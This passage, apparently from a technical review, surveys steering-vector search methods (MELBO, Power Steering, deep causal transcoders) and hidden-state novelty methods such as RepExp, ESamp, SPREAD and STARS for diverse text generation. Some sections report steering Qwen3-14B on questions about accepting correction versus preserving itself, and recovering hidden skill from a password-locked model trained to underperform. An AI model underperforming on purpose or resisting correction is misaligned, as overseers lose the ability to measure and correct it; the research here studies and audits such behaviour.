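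The singular vectors are also less distinct than in the example. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models and fitted their singular values with power laws, which decline gradually without a clear cut-off. *Power Steering* found that the values were nearly equal after about the first five. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two vectors is equally valid, so the individual vectors have no special meaning. Some of the vectors with nearly equal values still changed the model's behaviour.

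#### Comparison with MELBO on Qwen3-14B

*Power Steering* compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B, using questions about whether the model would accept correction or try to preserve itself. One question was whether it agreed to an update that would reward it for simpler language. Both methods produced 12 vectors from a single prompt, acting from layer 7 to layer 32. A third method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), used the difference between average activations for opposite answers to 150 prompts.

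The best MELBO vector and the best Power Steering vector changed the answers to a similar degree, and both changed them more than CAA did. The two methods' vectors also overlapped more than chance would predict. But strong steering with either method often left the model unable to give a clear answer, which never happened with CAA. With every method, the model still gave answers the experimenter did not want to many questions.

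The comparison with CAA was slightly uneven, because the other methods' vectors were selected from 12 candidates by how well they moved the answers. A later, broader version of the work, Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, tested the same model on seven sets of questions. Power Steering closely matched MELBO in how much it shifted the probabilities of the answers. MELBO had a modest advantage when the model wrote full answers, which suggests that the linear approximation misses something, though not much on this task.

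#### Arithmetic again

*Power Steering* also repeated the arithmetic experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model. It searched 378 pairs of layers, and the best vector raised accuracy from about 6 to 90 per cent. The table shows how this vector did in a broader test.

| Task | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
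| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The model could already do arithmetic, since it got 97.5 per cent of plain multiplications right without the vector. The vector may only have helped the model interpret problems written with variables, which would explain why it did not help with word problems.

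*Power Steering* checked whether this direction occurs in the model's normal activations. On unsteered arithmetic prompts, the activations extended 3.68 times as far along the vector as along random directions. On word problems without maths, the ratio was 0.60. An ineffective vector from the same layer had a ratio of 0.34 on arithmetic. This is some evidence that the model already uses the direction for arithmetic, and it partly answers the objection about off-distribution activations. It does not show that unsteered activations ever extend as far along the direction as steering pushed them.

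A second effective vector had its highest ratio, 5.37, on the prompts without maths. It may capture a general tendency to answer questions at length, so a vector that improves arithmetic isn't necessarily specific to arithmetic.

The method worked less well on open-ended tasks. For stories and code, most vectors changed only the style or format. One vector, however, made Qwen3-8B decline to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper, which it normally did. An earlier, informal attempt to use the same kind of directions in Qwen-1.8B had found nothing interesting at any vector length. That attempt looked at only a few directions for one prompt, so the success of Power Steering may be due largely to searching many pairs of layers.

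### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors for writing code

The example with J = (3, 4) has a counterpart in a real model. MELBO had found a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code, even when the question was not about programming. Another researcher then reversed the aim of the search, looking for vectors that, when added at layer 8, produced the same activations at layer 16 as the original. Each new vector also had to be orthogonal to all the vectors found so far.

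The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the search could find at most 2,048 orthogonal vectors. It produced 1,558 before further vectors shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language. Similar searches found about 800 vectors that made the model answer as an alien species and about 800 that made it write science problems.

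Orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour because the later layers can turn very different inputs into nearly the same result. Activations at layer 16 were very similar for different code vectors and much less similar for random ones. Because the search had selected the code vectors for this similarity, only the number of them is surprising.

One possible explanation is that the model has a single direction for code and every vector has a small component along it, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have components along (0.6, 0.8). The squares of the cosines between any direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can have a typical cosine of no more than 1/√800, or about 0.035. At that limit, each new vector, with a length of about 20, would give a push of 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector had a length of 7, so it would need a cosine of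 about 0.1 to give the same push. A vector pointing exactly along the code direction could have the same effect with a length of only 0.7. Finding such a vector would strongly support this explanation.

The model's response must depend on more than the push along one direction, which counts against the simplest linear explanation. In a linear map, the average of several vectors has the average of their effects. For example, if J = (3, 4), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) change the output by 3 and 4, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), changes it by 3.5. If the model responded linearly, the average of 20 code vectors would therefore still have produced code. It did so only after the researcher multiplied it by √20, which restored the original length.

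The vectors might also be artefacts of off-distribution activations, though nobody has settled the question. They were almost three times as long as the original, and the ones scaled down to its length stopped working. But they had the same effect on various prompts, which a chance combination of activations might not have.

Under any of these explanations, a collection of 800 orthogonal vectors could produce only one behaviour. A diversity search whose archive described vectors by the model's answers would put nearly all of them in one cell.

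Power Steering doesn't fully avoid this problem either. Its singular vectors have different effects on the later layer's activations, but several vectors from the same pair of layers could each cause the same change in behaviour, because the remaining layers can turn different activations into the same answer.

### Deep causal transcoders

Another limitation of singular vectors is that they are always orthogonal, while the directions a model uses may not be. Suppose one later number depends on the direction (1, 0) and another on (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. The first singular vector is (0.92, 0.38), which is halfway between the two directions and raises both numbers equally. The second is (−0.38, 0.92), which lowers the first number and raises the second, so neither singular vector isolates one of the two directions.

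Deep causal transcoding, a successor to MELBO, tries to recover such directions by taking the curvature of the network into account. It imitates the layers between the two measured points with a much simpler network:

Z(θ) − Z(0) ≈ Σₗ αₗ σ(vₗ · θ) uₗ

Each vₗ is a direction in the early layer that can serve as a steering vector, uₗ is the change it causes in the later layer, and αₗ is its strength. If σ(x) = x, finding the directions means computing the singular vectors of the Jacobian. With σ(x) = x² the method uses second derivatives, and with σ(x) = eˣ − 1 it uses derivatives of every order. The exponential version is closely related to MELBO's original objective.

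In a test on a chat model with 7 billion parameters, each version learned 512 directions from between 2 and 16 prompts. Each was scored by how far its best direction shifted the start of the model's answers between two chosen words on new prompts. The exponential version did best for every number of prompts, followed by the quadratic and then the linear version. This fits the idea that the model's directions are not orthogonal. It seems to conflict with Power Steering's success, but Power Steering was compared with MELBO on another model and other tasks, and MELBO did slightly better on written answers.

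The exponential version is also fast, and can learn 512 vectors for one prompt in around 30 seconds on a single GPU. It needs only about ten rounds. In each round it makes the vectors orthogonal, then improves them all at once without that constraint.

In theory, the method penalises pairs of similar directions. For two directions, the penalty is proportional to

(u₁ · u₂) × (exp(v₁ · v₂) − 1)

If the steering vectors v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal, the second factor is e⁰ − 1 = 0, so there is no penalty even when their effects are identical. Many of the learned directions did have overlapping effects. By one arbitrary threshold, 240 of the 512 produced the same behaviour. The average of these 240 worked better than a typical one but not as well as the best, so they were probably not just noisy copies of one ideal vector.

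The method could also recover part of a hidden ability. Other researchers had trained a mathematics model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65 per cent of problems with the password and 3 per cent without it. The best of 512 steering vectors, chosen using 32 problems, raised the score without the password to 23 per cent on 100 new problems, recovering about a third of the difference. The search used eight questions and no correct answers to learn the vectors, but choosing among them required correct answers.

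### Twenty adapters trained to answer differently

MELBO measures change in a later layer, but a search can also measure change in the model's output. Another researcher trained 20 sets of adapters on Qwen1.5-14B to make its next-token probabilities differ as much as possible from the usual ones. With that goal alone, the model produced gibberish, because spreading probability over many unlikely tokens is an easy way to make the probabilities different. So the researcher added a second term to the objective that rewarded confident predictions.

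The researcher then tried to replace each set of adapters with a steering vector, the average difference between the activations with and without the adapters. A language model described how the adapters and the vector each changed the answers, and the similarity of the two descriptions measured how much of the behaviour the vector had preserved. Five of the 20 vectors were interpretable and matched their adapters well.

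Three of the five perturbations had a clear effect. One made the model ask follow-up questions, one made it preach, and one made it show more empathy. The fourth brought an extra character into the conversation when added, and made the model write poetically and with alliteration when subtracted. The fifth made the model more likely to mention that it was an AI, but was less reliable on other prompts.

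The remaining 15 may reflect a limit of steering with a single vector rather than a failure of the search. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector could not reproduce this. If a single vector cannot express some behaviours, a collection of steering vectors will miss them however long the search runs.

This experiment did even less than MELBO to make its solutions differ from one another. The objective rewarded each set of adapters for differing from the original model, but not for differing from the other sets. Any variety came from separate training runs, and all 20 could have learned the same behaviour, such as preaching.

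### Robot directions spread apart by their effects

In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of steering vectors rather than the vectors themselves. They worked with robots, but the method would also suit a language model. Their policies are large, frozen networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These policies often reach for the wrong object even when they are able to grasp the right one.

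The policy starts with random noise and turns it into a sequence of movements in several steps. Gökmen and colleagues add a direction to its internal activations at each of these steps. They measure the effect u of a direction as the change it causes in the policy's prediction, scaled to length 1, and train 64 directions together to minimise

−(1/N) Σₖ log (Aₖ / Bₖ)

Aₖ is the sum of the similarities between the effects of direction k in different scenes, and Bₖ is the sum of the similarities between its effects and those of all the other directions. The similarity of two effects u₁ and u₂ is exp(u₁ · u₂ / T), where T is a constant. A direction scores well if its effects are similar across scenes and different from those of the other directions.

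This objective would reject the two redundant vectors in the example with J = (3, 4), which MELBO's constraint would allow because they are orthogonal. Their effects, 3 and 4, both become 1 when scaled to length 1, so the effects count as identical.

After training, the researchers measure how far and which way each direction moves the robot's gripper. Given a target, such as a point a person clicks in the camera image, they can look up the direction whose measured effect fits best. They can also use gradients to find a suitable mixture of all 64 directions.

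On 62 simulated tasks that the policy found difficult, looking up one direction raised the success rate from 5.3 to 17.4 per cent, and mixing several raised it to 20.6 per cent. Searching for the best mixture of 64 random directions of the same lengths gave a success rate of 4.9 per cent. This is a stronger control than Mack and Turner's because it has a measured outcome and applies the same search to the random directions. On a real robot arm, the score rose from 32 to 79 per cent.

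With mixtures, increasing the number of directions from 16 to 64 raised the success rate on the difficult tasks from 14.0 to 20.6 per cent, but doubling it to 128 raised the rate only to 21.5 per cent. Steering lowered the success rate when the policy would have acted correctly without it. In tasks where only the appearance of the objects had changed, the rate fell from 86.5 to 73.2 per cent.

To discourage unnatural results during the search, Gökmen and colleagues also identified the main ways in which movements vary in human demonstrations and penalised any part of an effect that fell outside them. Without this penalty, the predicted paths were 14.0 times as rough as the normal policy's, instead of 5.8 times, and the success rate from looking up a single direction fell to 13.8 per cent. The penalty applies only to the movements, so the activations could still be unusual even when the movement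 looks natural.

The researchers prove that steering can only make existing movements more or less likely, and can't create a movement that the policy gives zero probability. But a policy that starts from random noise may give a tiny probability to a very wide range of movements, which would make this limit loose.

### No archive of steering vectors yet

There appears to be no published MAP-Elites archive of steering vectors. The closest methods are QD-LLM, which searches input embeddings, and BFM-QD, which searches the codes of a robot policy. The methods described here have some of the parts needed to build such an archive.

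| Method | What counts as good | What keeps solutions apart | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELBO | a large change in a later layer | orthogonal vectors, random starts | every vector |
| Power Steering | a large linear effect on a later layer | orthogonal vectors | the top vectors for each pair of layers |
| Deep causal transcoding | a large, predictable change in a later layer | repeated orthogonalisation | a fixed number of vectors |
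| The 20 adapters | different but confident output | separate training runs | every set of adapters |
| Robot directions | the same effect in every scene | a penalty for similar effects | a fixed number of directions, with their measured effects |

Power Steering's map of layer pairs is a little like a MAP-Elites archive in that it is a grid showing the strongest result in each cell. But its axes describe where the vector acts rather than what it makes the model do, so the same behaviour can fill many cells. The search also never uses a vector from one cell to improve another.

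The robot directions come closer to quality-diversity search, because a user can find each one by its recorded effect. But they do not compete locally. If two directions move the gripper the same way, training pushes them apart instead of keeping the better one. The number of directions is also fixed before anyone knows how many distinct effects exist.

In a real archive, the descriptor would have to come from the model's answers to several prompts. It could record the language, the topic, and whether the model shows its working. Fitness could measure how fluent the answers are and how consistently the behaviour appears. The seven vectors that produced step-by-step arithmetic would then compete for one cell and the 800 code vectors for another. Mack and Turner similarly call for measures of diversity and fluency, so that auditors can focus on the vectors that best combine the two.

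Random mutation would fill such an archive poorly, because most random changes to a steering vector have little effect on the model's behaviour. The search could instead mix a dozen singular vectors and vary their proportions, much as CMA-MEGA does with gradients. It would then search over 12 numbers instead of several thousand, but it would miss any behaviour that depends on other directions.

Testing the vectors would take most of the compute. Deep causal transcoding can learn 512 vectors in half a minute because it doesn't generate any text. Placing those vectors in an archive using 20 prompts each would require the model to generate 10,240 answers, and a search with 100 rounds of that size would require more than a million.

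## Novelty in hidden states as a guide to text generation

A language model can attempt the same maths problem many times and get different answers, because it samples each token from a probability distribution. When a program can check the answers, one correct attempt in a hundred may be enough. But many attempts repeat the same approach, and often the same mistake, in slightly different words.

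Several research groups have tried to make a model's answers more varied by comparing their hidden states, the activation vectors the model computes at each token. An answer counts as new if its hidden states differ from those of the others. Like TensorFuzz, these methods use activations as the behaviour descriptor, but they look for correct answers instead of faults.

Researchers usually measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, its pass@1 is 10 per cent and its pass@10 is 65 per cent.

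### The elliptical bonus

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, describe each answer by a single vector h, the average of the last layer's hidden states over all the answer's tokens. Their method, RepExp, scores the novelty of an answer with the elliptical bonus:

bonus(h) = hᵀS⁻¹h, where S = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors of earlier answers to the same question, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ, called the regulariser, ensures S has an inverse. S measures how far the earlier answers extend in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse gives a low score to directions they have already covered.

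Suppose λ = 1 and the vector (1, 0) has occurred three times. Each occurrence adds 1 to the first diagonal entry of S, so S now has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/4 = 0.25, while (0, 1) gets 1. The table compares the bonus with nearest-neighbour novelty for k = 1.

| Candidate | Elliptical bonus | Distance to nearest earlier vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
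| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.25 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour novelty would select (−1, 0), but that vector counts as familiar under the bonus because it lies on the same line as (1, 0). The bonus also depends on a vector's length, so (2, 0) scores as high as (0, 1) despite its familiar direction. The bonus for a repeated vector keeps falling with each repeat. A second (1, 0) would have scored 0.5 and a tenth would score 0.1, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance is zero from the first repeat onwards.

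The formula comes from linear regression, where it gives an upper bound on the error of a prediction at h, given the data already seen. Before applying it, Tuyls and colleagues compress each vector to 512 numbers with a random projection and subtract the average vector of all answers to the same question.

### Choosing which answers to check

In the first experiments, the model stays frozen and RepExp chooses from a large pool of finished answers. It picks the first at random, then repeatedly picks the answer with the highest bonus and adds its vector to S. A checker looks only at the chosen answers. For most tasks the pool holds 6,400 answers per question, so the method saves checking time but not computing time. That could be worthwhile if an expert has to do the checking.

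Tuyls and colleagues counted how many answers the checker went through to find a correct one. With random picks from a pool of N answers, of which c are correct, the average is (N + 1)/(c + 1). If 63 of 6,400 answers are correct, the average is about 100.

The experiments used Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral models on three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2025), the number puzzle Game of 24, and Python exercises. RepExp needed fewer checks than random picks for most combinations of model and task. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, it improved efficiency by at least 50 per cent on every task except AIME. The gains were largest on hard questions. On the hardest Game of 24 puzzles, RepExp made Phi-4 three times as efficient at finding correct answers.

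The weakest models, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, gained nothing from the bonus or did worse with it, perhaps because their hidden states distinguish answers less well. The bonus also did not help when the pool was sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel in activation space without being correct. Novelty search had the same problem in the maze without outer walls.

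A second version applies the bonus during generation, by raising the scores of tokens that would lead to unfamiliar hidden states. On 200 hard MATH questions, it solved more problems than ordinary sampling only once the budget reached between 512 and 640 answers per question, depending on the strength of the bonus. With smaller budgets, it solved fewer. It is also slower than generating more answers with ordinary sampling, because it has to run the model once for each candidate token.

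### Training with the bonus

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a reward. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question, scores them, and shifts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. This usually raises pass@1 but can reduce variety so much that the trained model does worse than the original when both get hundreds of attempts.

Tuyls and colleagues changed the reward to

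reward = correctness (1 or 0) + 0.01 × bonus

Each answer receives a bonus of at most 1, based on a comparison with the other seven answers in its group. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.01, however unusual it is. The bonus separately ranks the correct answers and the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct, only the bonus distinguishes them.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RepExp was compared with the untrained model and with versions trained using ordinary GRPO and Unlikeliness, a GRPO variant that gives larger rewards for correct answers the model was unlikely to produce. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 samples from the RepExp model gave the same pass rate as 256 from the GRPO model. Across AIME, MATH and GSM8K, RepExp needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples than GRPO to match its pass@256. It also avoided the usual loss of variety at large k.

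RepExp's advantage over Unlikeliness was smaller. On AIME 2024, RepExp did slightly worse with budgets below 64 samples and better with larger ones. The researchers left out several other changes that the Unlikeliness method normally includes, so the comparison isolates the two rewards but doesn't show how RepExp would compare with the complete method. They also used the same 30 AIME problems to choose when to stop training and to measure the result. They did this for every method, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

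The bonus was switched off for questions where all eight answers were wrong, because keeping it on made the results worse. Yet correctness gives the model no guidance on these questions, so novelty might have been most useful there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the bonus preserves varied approaches when some of them work, but weaker evidence that it helps a model find its first successful one.

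Other novelty rewards have had mixed results. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains a small network for each of several layers to predict the output of a fixed random network that receives the hidden states, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. The method outperformed DAPO, a widely used training method, and also did so with other novelty bonuses, so the elliptical formula is not essential. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) rewarded an agent for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent solved four new problems but no longer solved three others, a smaller net gain than it made without the bonus. That bonus ignored hidden states, but the experiment doesn't show that using them would have worked better. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different query sequences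 per problem, so there was little variety left to add.

### Exploratory Sampling

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Exploratory Sampling (ESamp), a method that encourages variety during generation without retraining the language model. As the model writes, a small network called the distiller learns to predict the last layer's hidden state from the first layer's. After the distiller has seen several similar passages, it should predict the hidden states of another one well, so a large error suggests that the model is doing something new.

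ESamp turns both the real and the predicted hidden states into logits, the values before softmax, and exaggerates the difference:

new logits = model's logits + β × (model's logits − distiller's logits)

Suppose the model's logits for two possible next words are 2.0 and 1.5, and the distiller's are 2.4 and 0.5. With β = 0.25, the new logits are 1.9 and 1.75, and the second word's probability rises from 38 to 46 per cent. Answers written in parallel can all train the same distiller, so an approach used in one answer becomes easier for it to predict in the others.

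The formula has a milder effect than Zeng and colleagues suggest when they describe it as suppressing approaches that other answers have already taken. When the distiller predicts the last layer perfectly, the two sets of logits are equal and the model samples as usual.

ESamp raised Qwen3-8B's pass@64, averaged over three random seeds, from 70.0 to 80.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 58.9 to 67.8 per cent on AIME 2025. Each set has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to three more problems solved. With only eight answers per problem, ESamp lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 51.4 to 46.2 per cent. The extra computation slowed generation by less than 5 per cent.

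In another set of runs on Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues compared ESamp with three alternatives. The first replaced the distiller's error with random noise of the same size. The second trained the distiller to predict token probabilities instead of hidden states. The third was OverRIDE, a separate method that discourages tokens used in earlier answers.

| Method | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@64 |
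|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.6 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 58.9 |
| ESamp | 70.0 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 63.9 |
| Random noise | 66.6 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 60.0 |
| Distiller for token probabilities | 47.6 | 53.3 | 37.4 | 43.3 |
| OverRIDE | 63.4 | 70.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |

Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the error matters. The comparison between hidden states and token probabilities is less informative, because the distiller for token probabilities was unstable and did much worse than ordinary sampling. This suggests that its training failed rather than that token probabilities lack useful information.

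Novelty may not fully explain ESamp's gains. An older technique, contrastive decoding, boosts tokens that a large model prefers more strongly than a small one does, and it can improve the text even when variety is not a goal. ESamp's formula has the same form, with the distiller as the weaker model. ESamp also raised the average accuracy of single answers in several tests, for example from 43.4 to 51.8 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems, and greater variety between answers would not by itself raise that average. Zeng and colleagues compared ESamp with contrastive decoding on other models, but not on GPT-OSS-20B, because no smaller model shares its vocabulary.

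Testing a distiller trained in advance on unrelated text and then frozen would help separate the two explanations. If it worked as well as the normal one, learning from the other answers could not be the cause. The closest existing test compared using one distiller per problem with sharing one across all problems in a batch. Separate distillers led to about one more solved problem on AIME 2024 but slightly worse results on programming.

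### SPREAD

SPREAD changes the activations themselves to push parallel answers apart. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, pause the model after 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens and collect the last layer's activation vector from each answer. They calculate a different steering vector for each answer and add it at every token until the next pause. The steering vectors maximise

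log det[I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)], with ‖vᵢ‖² = αᵢ

The columns of H are the activation vectors, those of V are the steering vectors, and αᵢ fixes the length of each push. The determinant measures how much space the vectors span. For two vectors, it is 1 plus their squared lengths plus the squared area of the parallelogram they form. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) give 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.36 = 3.36. Two identical unit vectors would give 3, and two perpendicular ones would give 4.

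RepExp increases the same kind of volume by choosing answers instead of moving them. Adding an answer with vector h to the earlier ones multiplies the determinant of S by 1 + bonus(h). In the example with three copies of (1, 0), the determinant is 4. A fourth copy would raise it to 5, while (0, 1) would raise it to 8.

Tran and colleagues compared SPREAD with ordinary sampling on AIME 2024, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, using two small Qwen models at five temperatures, for a total of 30 comparisons. With the weaker of their two steering strengths, SPREAD had a higher pass rate in 21 comparisons, the same rate in two and a lower one in seven, although they describe it as consistently at least as good as ordinary sampling. On OlympiadBench, the largest of the three sets, its pass rate was higher in five comparisons and lower in five. They used only one random seed, so small differences could be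 due to chance.

The evidence for greater variety is also weak. GPT-4.1-mini counted the distinct approaches in each set of answers, and on MATH500 and OlympiadBench the averages with and without SPREAD never differed by more than 0.12. On AIME 2024, the answers generated with SPREAD sometimes contained almost twice as many approaches. But the baseline's counts changed erratically as the temperature fell. For one model they went from 6.67 to 3.60, 3.37, 6.17 and 2.97, which is hard to explain by any real change in the answers.

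One possible reason for the small effect is that the pushes are very short. Tran and colleagues set αᵢ to C‖hᵢ‖/p, where p is the number of activations, 1,536, and C is 1 or 10. For an activation vector of length 100, C = 1 gives a push of length 0.26. The position of the push also matters because no later layer processes the steered activations, so SPREAD can affect the rest of the reasoning only by changing which token comes next.

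### STARS

STARS, which an overlapping group of researchers introduced in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), steers much more strongly and at every token. It adds steering vectors to the outputs of one layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, so later layers can respond to the change. STARS also maximises the volume of the steered activations, but requires the steering vectors to be orthogonal and equally long. Orthogonal vectors can still produce the same behaviour, as with the 800 vectors for writing code.

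An exact solution would take too long to compute at every token, so STARS starts with random orthogonal vectors, at right angles to all the current activations, and improves them in a single step. Their squared length is C‖H‖², where C is 0.1 or 0.5 and ‖H‖ is the largest singular value of the activation matrix. If 20 answers had identical activation vectors of length 1, ‖H‖ would be √20, and C = 0.5 would shift each activation by a vector of length 3.2, so the steered activations could easily be off-distribution.

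#### Writing software tests

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues had the model write 20 tests for each of a set of programs and measured the tests' line coverage. They compared STARS with random steering vectors and with vectors that push each answer away from the average activation. The table gives the results in per cent for Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1.0, with every steering method at a strength of 0.5.

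| Method | Tests with valid syntax | Tests that run | Line coverage, one test | Line coverage, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 18.1 | 11.9 | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Random vectors | 22.2 | 15.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
| Away from the average | 83.1 | 58.1 | 69.5 | 74.3 |
| STARS | 72.2 | 41.9 | 82.2 | 91.1 |

Much of STARS's gain over ordinary sampling may come from producing more valid code rather than more varied tests, because more than four fifths of the unsteered model's tests were not valid code. Most of the gain also appears in the coverage of a single test, which does not depend on tests complementing one another. The comparison with pushing away from the average is better evidence that variety helps, because that method produced more tests that ran, but STARS covered more of the code.

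The random vectors are a weaker control than they seem. Zhu and colleagues use the same strength settings for all three methods, but the setting scales the square of a vector's length in STARS and equals the length itself in the formula for pushing away from the average. The pushes may therefore have differed greatly in size. Random orthogonal vectors of the same length as those in STARS would be a fairer test, especially since STARS begins with such vectors.

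With the other model, Gemma-1.1-2B, STARS raised line coverage from 5.4 to 34.8 per cent at the same temperature, but the share of tests with valid syntax fell from 89.9 to 79.8 per cent. Fewer than 4 per cent of the model's tests ran with either method.

#### Generating scientific ideas

In another experiment, models proposed four research ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them out of 10. At a temperature of 0.2, STARS raised Qwen2.5-3B's diversity score from 2.60 to 5.08, averaged over three seeds. Its originality score fell from 5.83 to 5.56.

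Raising the temperature worked just as well. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.0 scored 5.27 for difference and 6.01 for originality, both higher than STARS at 0.2. STARS at 1.0 raised the difference score further, to 5.75, but again lost some originality.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, ordinary sampling for the keyword "periodic table" produced four versions of an interactive app. STARS produced one app, a system for predicting reactions, a table that includes quantum states, and a plan to match medical treatments to genetic variations using the periodic table's structure. The last idea is different but makes little scientific sense.

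### Where correctness enters

None of these methods can use hidden states to recognise a correct answer. In RepExp's selection experiments, ESamp and SPREAD, a checker measures quality only after the search has finished. In RepExp's training experiments, correctness is part of the reward and always outweighs novelty. STARS does not measure correctness during generation, and the results on its two tasks are evaluated by running the code or by asking another model.

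The language model's own probabilities provide a rough measure of quality. RepExp chooses from answers the model has already written, and ESamp only adjusts the model's probabilities, so both depend on the model to keep most answers plausible. When it doesn't, as with a weak model or a high temperature, rewarding novelty starts to favour nonsense.

Some researchers have also used the bonus on tasks without an automatic checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes it as an optional reward, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a version for pairs of answers when training on human preferences. In such tasks, a strange answer that an imperfect judge happens to rate highly could earn both the bonus and the judge's reward.

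These methods also lack the local competition of MAP-Elites. RepExp's chosen answers form a kind of archive, but a correct answer never replaces a wrong one that used the same approach. An archive with one cell per approach could keep the clearest correct proof for each. Pass@k would not reward this, since one correct answer scores the same as ten that use different methods.

### What the hidden states contribute

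The results for RepExp and ESamp are good evidence that differences between hidden states are related to differences that matter for solving problems, but they don't show which differences those are. Two answers may have distant hidden states because they use different theorems, or because one is in French or uses longer equations. Distances in the last layer are especially hard to interpret because the model calculates the next token directly from that layer, so an average over it must contain a lot of information about an answer's wording.

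*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedding models, separate networks that turn finished text into vectors, on maths answers. None reliably detected a difference in approach once the answers no longer differed in obvious surface features. This weakens the part of ESamp's evidence for greater variety that comes from embedding distances.

Hidden states may capture differences between solutions better than text embeddings do. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) grouped answers by type of solution and averaged each group's vectors at ten points along the reasoning. The resulting paths were more clearly separated in hidden states than in text embeddings. But the comparison used a compressed plot of group averages, which can look well separated even when individual answers overlap. A more direct test would run RepExp's selection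 on the same pool of answers with each kind of vector and compare how many checks each one requires.

The choice of layer has received little systematic study. Tuyls and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the last or second-to-last token, but all of these versions used the last layer. Zeng and colleagues chose ESamp's layers for speed, because starting from the first layer gives the distiller the most time to finish its prediction.

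Zhu and colleagues tried STARS at every layer, using a tenth of the test-writing data. The best was layer 3 of 18 in Gemma and layer 6 of 28 in Qwen, counting from zero. The rankings had no simple pattern. Gemma's second-best layer was 16, near the end, and in Qwen layer 12 ranked about ninth while layer 13 was almost the worst. The ranking combined coverage with the validity of the tests, so a layer may rank well simply because strong steering there leaves the tests valid. Placement within the layer also mattered. When STARS added its vectors after the attention step, directly to the residual stream, the weaker setting gave Gemma more than three times the coverage, but the stronger one reduced it to almost zero.

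To find the features responsible, a researcher could measure how much each SAE feature contributed to the bonus of the answers that RepExp chose. They could then remove one group of features at a time, such as those for language or formatting, and repeat the selection to see which groups the gain depends on. If the gain remained without the features for wording but disappeared without those for mathematical methods, that would be much stronger evidence that the search had followed differences in reasoning.
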